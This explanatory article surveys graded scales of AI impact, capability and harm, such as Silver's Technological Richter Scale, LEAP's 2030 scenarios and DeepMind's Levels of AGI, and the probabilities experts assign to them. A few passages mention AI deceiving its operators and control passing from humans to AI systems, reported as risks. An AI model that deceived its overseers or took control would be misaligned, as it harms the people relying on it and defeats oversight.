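# Graded Scales of AI Danger and the Probabilities Experts Place on Them

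## What a scale of AI danger measures and how probabilities are placed on it

A graded scale of AI danger is a series of levels from ordinary to extreme, each defined by a description or a number. Some scales rank AI by how much it changes society, others by what it can do, the precautions it calls for, or the harm it causes. Researchers ask AI scientists, economists, experienced forecasters and members of the public how likely each level is by a given year.

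The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey that used the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level scale of impact on society devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, AI experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10, the top. The experts belong to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute surveys about once a month.

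Each step on such a scale is called a level. Level 8 is labeled "technology of the century". Different readers would interpret that label differently, so the scale adds anchors, which are examples or figures that fix what a level means. The anchors for level 8 are electricity and the automobile. The anchors for level 9 include agriculture, and the anchor for level 10 is the rise of humans.

Each panelist made a probability distribution by spreading 100 percentage points over six levels, from 5 to 10. Adding the points for a given level and every higher level gives the exceedance probability, which is the chance of reaching at least that level.

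| Level | Chance of exactly this level by 2040 | Chance of this level or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 11% |
| 9 | 24% | 35% |
| 8 | 35% | 70% |
| 5 to 7 together | 30% | 100% |

The figure 35% appears twice in the table with different meanings, and a newspaper could truthfully print either "35% chance of a technology of the century" or "70% chance of at least a technology of the century". Subtracting one cumulative probability from another also gives the probability of a single level. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a 63% chance of level 8 or above and a 32% chance of level 9 or above in the panel's first survey, in the summer of 2025, which leaves 31% for level 8 itself. The arithmetic works because these figures are averages. If every respondent's probabilities add up to 100%, the averages do too, but the medians may not.

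### Four things a scale can grade

Silver's scale grades impact on society, and LEAP's question specified *net* impact, but neither specifies whether the change is welcome. In the same spring survey, 57.5% of the experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive. A high level on an impact scale therefore measures danger only indirectly, because a change as large as the one agriculture brought could bring very large harms as well as very large gains.

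A capability scale grades what AI systems are able to do, whether or not anyone uses them for it. LEAP's scale has three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "slow progress" scenario, AI can handle roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. In "moderate progress" it can handle almost all such jobs of up to five days, and in "rapid progress" no human freelancer can outperform it. The instructions that Murphy and colleagues reproduce exclude adoption because regulation, social norms or slow integration might keep AI from being used for tasks it could do. A capability counts only if the system costs no more than a 2025 professional's pay for the same working time and is typically at least as reliable as people who do the task for a living.

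Safeguard scales come mostly from the companies that build the models. A developer's safety policy may name a capability threshold, an ability that moves a model to a higher danger level. The higher level requires precautions such as tighter security or limits on release. A forecast about safeguards is therefore partly a forecast of what a company or government will decide. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, just after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count as such a restriction because both models had already been released.

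Harm scales grade damage, usually in deaths or money. The same survey's lower threshold was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Its upper threshold was a catastrophe that kills more than one person in ten worldwide within five years.

A system can rank high on one of these scales and low on another, as an earlier version of Mythos did in the spring of 2026. On May 8 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that a preview of the model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3 hours and 6 minutes. Less than three weeks earlier, the best figure had been an hour and a half. Anthropic was voluntarily withholding the model at the time, and some LEAP panelists took that as evidence that dangerous capability had arrived. Mythos therefore ranked high on capability and had already prompted a serious safeguard, but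 its impact on society must still have been small because few people were allowed to use it.

AI can also cause major harm before it becomes highly capable. LEAP's panelists most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the likely sources of a major harm event. A system that people have trusted with something important can cause such an error without being especially capable.

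### The spacing of levels, and where one ends

Every graded scale is ordered, so a higher level means more of whatever the scale grades. Some are also logarithmic, meaning each step multiplies the quantity instead of adding to it. On the earthquake scale from which Silver took the name, each whole unit is a tenfold increase in measured ground motion. LEAP described the technological version in its question as "roughly logarithmic" but gave no multiplier, so panelists know that level 9 is far above level 8 but not how far. The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios have an order but no defined spacing.

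The spacing between levels matters for any arithmetic with the level numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the mean expected level among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 in 2025 to 8.06 in 2026. Suppose one expert is certain of level 8 and another is split evenly between levels 7 and 9. Both have a mean of 8. If each level had ten times the impact of the one below, and level 7 had an impact of 1, the first expert would expect an impact of 10 and the second an impact of 50.5, the average of 1 and 100. The mean level is a fair summary of where opinion is centred, but it leaves out most of the information relevant to extreme outcomes. The exceedance probabilities for the top levels are a better guide to those outcomes.

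Levels also differ in whether they overlap. The levels of the impact scale are exclusive categories, so AI in 2040 will be on only one of them, and the probabilities add up to 100%. The two harm thresholds are nested, because any event that killed a tenth of humanity would also have killed 50 people. Their probabilities are already exceedance probabilities, and adding them together would count the worst cases twice. For 2050 the median expert gave 62% for the lower threshold and 2% for the upper one, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Subtraction puts about 60 percentage points on events that meet the lower threshold but not the upper one. This is an approximation, since both figures are medians from separate questions, but it shows that most of the probability experts place on harm is for disasters of a size the world has seen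 before.

### What the percentage means

The 70% can be read as a degree of belief, since 2040 will happen only once and nobody can repeat it to count how often AI reaches level 8. A person who holds this belief should be indifferent between two tickets that pay the same prize, one if AI reaches level 8 or above, and the other if a ball drawn blind from an urn with 70 red balls out of 100 is red.

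A probability can also be interpreted through the forecaster's track record. If about seven in ten of the events a forecaster gave a 70% chance happened, whatever their subject, the forecaster is well calibrated, and the next 70% deserves some trust even if its subject is unique. A good deal of evidence suggests that groups can be well calibrated. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises an analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of about one million forecasting questions and contracts with known outcomes, from four platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched the rate at which events occurred, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. They were made hours to years ahead, and it is uncertain how much of their reliability carries over to AI in 2040 or 2050. The bias in consequential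 areas is a further reason for caution.

The institute told panelists that it would never declare an outcome for the impact scale question or score their answers, because the matter is "inherently subjective". Readers can judge the credibility of those percentages only by how well the same people forecast questions with clear outcomes.

Some percentages in this field are actual or expected shares of experts, rather than probabilities of events. LEAP's first paper prominently reports the figure 23% twice. One is the share of experts whose median forecast had AI scoring at least 90% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. The paper originally presented the other as the chance of the rapid-progress scenario. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that panelists had estimated what percentage of the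 panel would *choose* that scenario in 2030, and the institute corrected its wording. An expected share of votes can differ greatly from a probability. For example, someone who thought rapid progress impossible, but was sure that a quarter of the panel would vote "rapid" regardless, would answer 25%.

### Why a date has to be attached

An estimate such as "a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe" is incomplete without a deadline. A later deadline gives the event more time to happen, so the probability can only rise or stay the same. For an AI-related catastrophe, LEAP's median expert gave a 0.3% chance with a deadline of 2030 and a 2% chance with a deadline of 2050. The second estimate is nearly seven times the first, but most of the difference comes from the longer period rather than from a higher yearly risk. The survey took place in mid-2026, so if the deadlines are the ends of those years, the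 periods are about four and a half and twenty-four and a half years. Spread evenly, the estimates come to roughly 0.07% and 0.08% a year.

Vague dates make different people's estimates hard to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute presents those LEAP figures alongside an estimate it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Amodei is clearly far more worried than the median expert, but it is unclear by how much, because extinction is a much more extreme event than the death of a tenth of humanity and "the next few decades" might end before 2050 or well after it.

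### Forecasts with an "if" in them

All the impact scale's probabilities for 2040 are unconditional, so the forecaster has to weigh every way the world might go. A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that something else happens first. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) gives a political example. An ordinary question is whether the Democrats will win the next election, and a conditional one is how a Democratic win would affect the chances of a stock market crash.

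LEAP's survey of major risks used two of the capability scenarios as conditions. These are the median expert's probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe:

| Condition | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. An unconditional probability is the average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely each condition is. Someone who thought the slow and rapid worlds equally likely, and no other world possible, would average 1% and 5% to get 3% for 2050. The experts' actual overall figure is 2%, which lies between the two as it should.

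The institute claims only that the comparison between the rows *partially* identifies the additional risk from faster progress. Panelists explained in written comments that faster progress adds risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. But someone who imagines a world of rapid progress may also imagine fiercer competition or weaker regulation in it, and those would raise the estimate too.

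Conditions are easy to lose on the way to a headline. In the spring 2026 survey the median expert named 2050 as the year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined, in short, as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals across non-physical work at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The event in question was that a majority of LEAP panelists would agree such a system exists. The 2050 date assumed that this happens before 2100 at all, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. Experts put 75% of the conditional probability before 2065, which makes 60% unconditionally. The year by which AGI is as likely as not therefore falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (Multiplying two medians is rough, but the direction of the correction is not in doubt.)

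### The panel behind many of the estimates

LEAP began in June 2025, and the institute plans to run it for at least three years. In roughly the first year it held nine rounds of questions, called waves, typically with five or six questions each. By the end of the third wave, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers, contributors to leading models and staff of well-known think tanks.

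Besides the experts, the panel includes 60 superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments. Most qualified by finishing in the top 2% in a given year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. A third group consists of about 1,400 members of the American public, many of whom had been diligent participants in the institute's earlier studies.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters receive $1,000, and members of the public receive $8 per survey, plus prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons. Participants seem to take the task fairly seriously. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. They also wrote 1.7 million words explaining their answers, including more than 600,000 from experts and superforecasters.

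The panel's weak point is self-selection. Only about one in fourteen of the experts on the institute's sampling lists completed a survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, were overrepresented, at 28% of expert respondents compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the top AI companies were underrepresented, at 8% compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited population on these and several other traits, and the main results barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting can correct only for traits the institute recorded. It did not record experts' prior interest in forecasting the future of AI, which surely affects who signs up.

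## Ranking AI's impact against past technologies

The panel's forecasts for 2040 use a scale that Silver introduced in *On the Edge* (2024), a book about gamblers, investors and other professional risk-takers. The scale's lowest level is for ideas that never leave a person's head. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the definitions in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, and the table below condenses them.

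| Level | What qualifies | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half-formed thought | An idea in the shower |
| 2 | An idea that someone carries out but never spreads | A slightly better way to brine a chicken |
| 3 | An idea that enters the official record | A patent or a prototype |
| 4 | An invention that somebody pays for | A first sale, or a sale of the rights |
| 5 | A commercial success that matters in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos, the leading windshield wipers |
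| 6 | An invention that disrupts its field, with some effects beyond it | Post-it notes (6.0), the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading invention of its decade, with a measurable effect on daily life | Credit cards (a low 7), social media (a high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Automobiles, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
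| 10 | A technology that begins a new epoch for humanity and the planet | AI taking control from humans, or another "technological singularity" |

A technological singularity is a point at which technology advances too fast for people to foresee or control the results. Silver concedes that nuclear weapons are an odd fit for level 9, since people under a superpower's protection may hardly notice them day to day. He puts them there because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity, so he counts possible harm as well as change that has already happened.

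Silver based his scale on Richter's earthquake scale, making each level ten times as powerful as the one below it and about a tenth as common. The comparison is slightly off because Silver describes Richter's scale as a measure of energy, which rises about 32 times with each unit, while only ground motion rises tenfold. Nobody knows whether a technology's impact behaves more like ground motion or energy, so the figure of ten is a convention.

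### The question LEAP asked

LEAP's descriptions of levels 5 to 10 are close to Silver's, but a few of the examples differ. LEAP added the Industrial Revolution to level 9 and left the internet out of level 8. At level 10, it replaced Silver's examples from the future with one from the past, the rise of humans.

That last change lets panelists imagine quite different futures at level 10. Silver's main example is AI taking over humanity's dominant position. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* instead uses "Richter 10.0 AI" for a set of technologies, and its definition doesn't include loss of control. The technologies are AI that can do almost anything people can, including work that needs judgement and taste; robots that are nearly as good at physical tasks; and large advances in materials and manufacturing. One panelist's 11% might refer mostly to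 the first future and another's mostly to the second.

The border between levels 9 and 10 is also unclear in the historical record. Second Thoughts places only one earlier event at level 10, the emergence of the human species. Silver instead ties the present epoch to when humans became dominant and began to reshape the Earth, about 12,000 years ago. Agriculture began around then and did much of that reshaping, yet it is at level 9.

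LEAP decided never to resolve the question, so it could not pay for accuracy. Instead, it offered ten $200 prizes for the written explanations that its staff found most thoughtful and informative. Although the question is subjective, LEAP could have planned to resolve it with a panel vote on impact in 2040. Murphy and colleagues plan a similar vote for December 2030, when they will ask the panel which of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios best matches what happened.

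### The forecasts of spring 2026

Superforecasters gave almost the same answers as the experts in the April–May 2026 survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Level of AI's impact by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9 | 24% | 23% |
| 8 | 35% | 34% |
| 5 to 7 together | 30% | 34.5% |

Level 8 was the most popular choice among both experts and superforecasters. Among people who had also answered in 2025, 53% of experts and 43% of superforecasters gave it more probability than any other level. Experts put the chance of level 8 or above at 70%, and superforecasters put it at 65.5%.

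The public expects AI to have a smaller impact, with a mean level of 7.25, compared with 8.06 for experts and 7.89 for superforecasters. A typical member of the public expects an impact like that of social media, while a typical expert expects one like that of electricity. In the 2025 survey, the public put 43% on level 8 or above and 22% on level 9 or above. Its mean has risen by only 0.07 since then, so its view in 2026 was probably much the same.

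### How much depends on the top level

If Silver's factor of ten is right and a level 8 technology has an impact of 1, level 9 has an impact of 10 and level 10 has an impact of 100. The expected impact is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its probability. Using the experts' figures, level 8 contributes 0.35, level 9 contributes 2.4 and level 10 contributes 11. The 30% probability on lower levels adds at most 0.03. The total is about 13.8, and level 10 accounts for 80% of it.

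An impact of 13.8 corresponds to about 9.1 on the scale, a full level above the experts' mean of 8.06, which ignores the spacing between levels. Experts and superforecasters differ by only 2.5 percentage points on the probability of level 10, but that difference makes the experts' expected impact almost a quarter higher.

The result depends heavily on the multiplier. The next table repeats the calculation with other values, counting everything below level 8 as level 7.

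| Impact of each level relative to the one below | Expected impact (level 8 = 1) | Share supplied by level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 31% |
| 3 times | 2.2 | 46% |
| 10 times | 13.8 | 80% |
| 32 times | 121 | 93% |

Even if each level had only twice the impact of the one below, an 11% chance of level 10 would account for almost a third of the total. The figure of 100 for level 10 may also be too low, because the level has no ceiling. Mowshowitz suggests that AI might deserve an 11 because it would change the destiny of the universe as well as the Earth.

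### Whether "ten times" can be measured

Seismologists measure the size of each earthquake with instruments and then count how often each size occurs, so they discovered that large earthquakes are rarer. No instrument measures the impact of a technology. LEAP labels levels 6 to 9 technology of the year, decade, century and millennium. Each of these levels is ten times as rare as the one below by definition, but this doesn't show that its impact is ten times as large.

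The numbers can also give strange results if taken literally. If the VCR is a 6.85 and the wheel is at least a 9, the wheel had at least 140 times the impact of the VCR. That minimum seems far too low, since it is hard to believe that 140 inventions as important as the VCR could add up to one wheel. If the true ratio is larger, the steps near the top may be bigger than tenfold, which would make level 10 matter even more than the calculation above suggests.

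Silver places the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, somewhere in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6, so the blockchain should have had at least several times the microwave's impact. Mowshowitz tried comparing the two by monetary value. He asked the AI model Claude to estimate the microwave's worth and got $4.5 trillion in saved time alone, while all cryptocurrencies together had a market value of about $2 trillion. On those figures, the blockchain has had less than half the microwave's impact.

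The comparison is rough because the first number is a chatbot's estimate of past benefits, and the second is a market price that reflects hopes for the future. Mowshowitz calls the second number "super fake", partly because some of the coins are probably lost for good. Money would also be a poor measure for nuclear weapons, whose place at level 9 depends on a war that has not happened.

Mowshowitz also ran Twitter polls that asked people to choose between inventions. The blockchain lost badly to inventions from level 6, and the microwave lost to inventions from level 7. Electricity easily beat the internet and the automobile, although all three are at level 8. The results support Mowshowitz's proposal to move the blockchain down to "at best a low 6". Polls like these can rank inventions but can't measure the distances between them, because a person who thinks electricity slightly more important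 than the automobile casts the same vote as one who thinks it a thousand times more important.

LEAP's panelists disagreed about where AI stood in 2025. Those with low forecasts often placed it at level 5 or 6. Many with high forecasts thought it had already reached level 7, and some thought a case could be made for level 8 in advanced economies. On a strictly tenfold scale, levels 5 and 8 differ by a factor of a thousand. Since the panelists were all rating the same technology in the same year, some of the spread in their forecasts for 2040 must come from different readings of the levels. The order of the levels is therefore more reliable than their spacing, and the 80% is best taken as an illustration of how much could depend on the top level.

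Industry leaders use the same kind of number. Murphy and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in August 2025 that AI would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution". With the Industrial Revolution at level 9, that would put AI at level 10, though Hassabis's "10 times" is no easier to check than Silver's.

### The case for a lower level

The panelists who chose low levels in 2025 mostly argued that society would absorb AI slowly. One used the example of shipping, where a blockage in the Suez or Panama Canal would cost far more than it does now if world trade grew enormously. Similarly, the panelist argued, every part of the economy that AI cannot speed up will hold back the parts it can. This panelist thought there might be thousands or even millions of such bottlenecks, most of them invisible until everything around them accelerates. Others expected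 shortages of energy, chips and production capacity.

As a second argument, one panelist recalled that the integrated circuit took about 15 years to change electronics and computers took about 25. The internet took 15 years to produce the World Wide Web and another 10 or 15 to change people's lives. The end of 2040 is 18 years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. That would be enough time if AI spread like the integrated circuit, but if it spread like computers or the internet, its full effect would arrive between about 2047 and 2053. Panelists with high forecasts replied that people are adopting AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies. Some sceptics accepted this but still doubted that politics, regulation and culture could change quickly enough for AI to reach the top levels.

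The deadline strengthens the sceptics' case for reasons that have little to do with AI. Silver ranks old technologies by their impact to date, which for agriculture covers thousands of years, while LEAP asks about AI's impact by 2040. Someone could reasonably answer level 7 for 2040 and still expect level 9 by the end of the century.

Other sceptics doubted that AI had much to offer. "The average citizen will not have much benefit to buy from AI," one wrote, listing better games, cheaper goods and a robot to clean the house. Another compared current AI to "a super-Google search" that still depends on the data people give it. The first objection is weaker than it seems, because a technology can transform society without selling much to consumers. A panelist on the other side argued that if AI replaced human labour in most fields, it might force societies to adopt a new economic system, which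 would justify level 9 regardless of what people bought.

Mowshowitz disagrees with the sceptics even about what would happen if progress stopped. When GPT-4 was the standard, Mowshowitz argued that existing models would eventually bring AI to 8.0 as costs fell and people learned to use them, and that improvements already in sight would bring it to about 8.5. In this view, a disappointing AI is "only internet big", which is still level 8. But in another of the Twitter polls, only 45% agreed that the next generation of models, which has since been overtaken, would be enough to match the internet.

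The argument against a higher ranking that Mowshowitz takes most seriously is that AI may be near the top of an S-curve, where each further gain takes much more effort than the last. Unlike the argument from slow adoption, this one would also limit AI's impact after 2040.

### From impact to danger

Silver's chart divides each level into better and worse outcomes, with extraordinarily good ones at the far left. At level 10, the only outcomes are very good and very bad, and Silver gives the two even odds.

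Combining those odds with the experts' 11% gives a 5.5% chance of a very bad level 10 outcome by 2040. LEAP asked about catastrophe separately in its next survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute found a much lower median, 2% for 2050. The two figures are less inconsistent than they seem, because the 11% is an average, which a few very high answers can pull up, and because a future in which AI takes control from humans could be very bad without killing a tenth of them within five years. Still, the gap suggests that many experts would give better odds than Silver's.

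Mowshowitz thinks the chart is too pessimistic about the lower levels. If AI stayed at level 8, Mowshowitz would put the chance of an extraordinarily good result at 70% or more, and would worry mainly about some disruptive technology that can't be defended against. At level 7, Mowshowitz would put the chance of an at least substantially good result above 90%.

Mowshowitz sees no obvious way for AI to reach level 9, where it is as important as agriculture, and then stop, because systems that capable would probably help build systems smarter than any human. Mowshowitz counts that as level 10 even if humans stay in control. The experts' answers do not fit this view. If their 35% chance of AI reaching level 9 were spread evenly over the years 2027 to 2040, and level 10 always followed two years later, the chance of finding AI at level 9 at the end of 2040 would be only 5%, and the chance of level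 10 would be 30%. The experts gave 24% and 11%. Either they think AI can stay at level 9 for a long time, or they have not considered how it would stop there. If Mowshowitz is right, even Silver's odds would imply a 15% chance of a very bad outcome.

Mowshowitz also thinks those odds are too optimistic, arguing that people and companies that hand decisions to capable AI will outperform those that don't. Everyone will then come under pressure to hand over more, and control will pass to the AI systems without any sudden failure or revolt. This could happen even if developers had learned to make each system do what its owner wants, which Mowshowitz does not take for granted. To keep humans in charge, people would have to agree on a way to restrain that competition and then do it. Mowshowitz gives no figure for the odds, and says much of the remaining hope is that this reasoning is wrong.

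In *Book Review*, a review of Silver's book, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) praised the scale as a good way to get people to say where they place AI. He had found that most serious arguments for optimism are arguments that AI will not reach level 10, and that few explain how people would survive if it did. A single probability of disaster doesn't show whether someone doubts that AI will reach level 10 or expects people to survive it. One person might give level 10 a 4% chance and a 90% chance of going badly if it happens, while another might give it a 40% chance and a 9% chance of going badly. Both would report a 3.6% risk, but evidence that AI was approaching level 10 would alarm the first far more than the second.

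## Scales of what AI systems can do

A forecast that by 2040 AI will have had as much impact as agriculture did combines guesses about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. Capability scales cover only what AI can do. The main ones come from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. They use quite different rules to assign systems to levels.

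### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rated AI systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it does that well. The examples in the table date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
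|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculators | People doing small online jobs for a computer program |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None yet |
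| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

The percentiles compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared with that of adults fluent in English. A general system must reach the required performance on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and may do better on some. In 2023 ChatGPT was "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics, which kept it at level 1. Morris and colleagues later renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", but the September 2025 version of the paper still uses the 2023 examples.

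Nobody can place a current model on this scale with confidence, because Morris and colleagues left open which tasks count and how many a system has to pass. They expected the required share to be very high but below 100%, since generally intelligent people also fail at some things. It is easier to show that a system has not reached a level, because a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

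The scale also has only two values for generality, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), this was Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's main complaint in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which proposed five levels of generality based on how many kinds of task a system masters. An AI that could do only the work of accountants, lawyers and programmers would be far more general than a chess computer, but neither "narrow" nor "general" would describe it well.

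Morris and colleagues expected Expert AGI to displace workers in many industries, but also to make fewer simple mistakes than weaker systems. They thought extreme risks were most likely to emerge at the top two levels, where a system might deceive its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal. Autonomy has a separate scale, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent, because designers and users decide how much a system does unsupervised. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people can use even a very capable system only as a consultant.

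### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 OpenAI gave its employees a list of five stages, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) took from a document reproduced by Bloomberg:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
3. Agents, which can take actions
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organization

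The Edge Singapore adds that agents would be able to act for a user for several days, and that OpenAI considered the list a work in progress. Fortune (2024) objected that the stages never use the term AGI, although OpenAI said they were meant to track progress towards it.

The stages describe kinds of work but don't specify how well a system must do them. "Aid in invention" could describe a program that searches old patents or one that designs a new drug by itself. The order is also doubtful, because a system can do some of the work of stage 4 without being an agent. AlphaFold, which Morris and colleagues rate as superhuman, only predicts the shapes of proteins, but it helps scientists make discoveries.

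### The OECD's capability indicators

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* has nine separate scales. Each has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago to full equivalence with the human ability. To earn a level, a system must "consistently and reliably" have most aspects of the ability described at that level. The OECD's experts put language models at level 3 for language because the models had most of the abilities listed for that level, even though they invented facts, reasoned unreliably and could not keep learning.

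The ratings describe AI in November 2024. AI was at level 3 in language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. It was at level 2 in social interaction; problem solving; metacognition (the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking) and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. The range of scores is narrow partly because the experts used the lower levels of each scale for steps that AI had already taken and the upper levels for steps that remained. A 3 for both vision and language therefore doesn't mean that AI is equally close to human ability in both.

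The levels also don't line up across domains in other ways. A cure for hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false information, is at level 5 on the knowledge scale, but the closely related ability to evaluate knowledge critically is at level 3 on the metacognition scale. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to harmonise the levels.

Each rating also describes the best system in its domain. Creativity is rated 3 because of AlphaZero, a Google program that found surprising strategies in board games, while language models were typically at level 2. No single system had all nine ratings, so the table describes the whole field. The OECD (2026) has since used the table to estimate how exposed different occupations are to AI. It suits that purpose because some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robots and machine vision.

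### Milestones on the way to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines the levels below mainly by which people an AI could replace.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the entire coding staff of a project that is trying to build AGI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Fully automate AI research, with research taste that matches the top human researcher's |
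| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the project's top researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Research taste is skill in choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The group gives AI research three milestones of its own because it expects AI that improves AI to speed up everything that follows. The doubled gaps make sense only if the abilities of people and machines can be measured in the same way, so the top of this scale has the same spacing problem as Silver's.

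In 2026 the group described two of the milestones as choices a company would make. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that an automated coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, applied a similar test to the superhuman AI researcher, based on whether the company would rather have only AI researchers or the best human researchers in the world with no AI. A company that prefers the AI might still get better results from people and AI together, so AI could pass this test without making human researchers obsolete. Under the 2025 definition, reaching the milestone would make them obsolete.

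### Three scenarios for 2030

LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios are short descriptions of the world at the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues reproduce the full text, which covers many of the same tasks from one scenario to the next.

| Task | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI handles about half of those that take an experienced person eight hours | AI handles almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
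| Research | AI writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student but rarely finds new, workable solutions to hard problems | Autonomous laboratories with human assistants make rapid advances, but no revolutions | AI researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months and create game-changing technologies |
| Novels | Heavy human rewriting is necessary | Mainstream publishers could release them after normal editing | A novel could win a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
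| Household robots | In some modern homes, they make coffee and load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help | They do this in any US home, as fast and reliably as most people | They do this in any home in the world, better than most people, and fix the plumbing if necessary |

In the summer of 2025, experts expected, on average, that 28% of the panel would choose the slow scenario in 2030, 49% the moderate one and 23% the rapid one. These percentages are predicted vote shares rather than probabilities that each scenario will occur.

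Four years before the deadline, AI fits different scenarios on different tasks. On software, it is probably between the slow and moderate scenarios. In May 2026, METR found that the Mythos preview had an 80% success rate on tasks of about three hours, which did not settle whether AI could do half of all eight-hour jobs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the median expert expected AI to reach 80% on eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The slow scenario requires only about 50%, and AI has improved since May, so AI has probably met that standard already. The moderate scenario's standard, "almost all" jobs of up to five days, is much higher, and a freelance client's request is often vaguer than a test task.

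AI already seems to be helping AI research more than it does in the slow scenario, where it assists researchers with chores such as copy editing and data analysis. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's help was making AI progress about 1.7 times as fast as in the past, which is more than such chores would suggest. At that pace, a year's progress takes about seven months. This is still far short of the rapid scenario, in which AI does years of work in months or less.

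Other research is harder to place on the scale. The rapid scenario includes revolutionary energy-storage materials and bespoke cancer cures, which both require experiments. AI researchers can run their experiments on computers, but doctors have to test a cancer drug on patients, so faster progress in AI research is weak evidence about how fast AI can transform laboratory science.

Novels are difficult for a different reason, which is that placing them in a scenario depends on literary judgment. The line between the slow and moderate scenarios depends on how much an editor would have to rewrite, and the line between moderate and rapid depends on the taste of prize juries. Two panelists could read the same AI-written novel in 2030 and reasonably put it in different scenarios.

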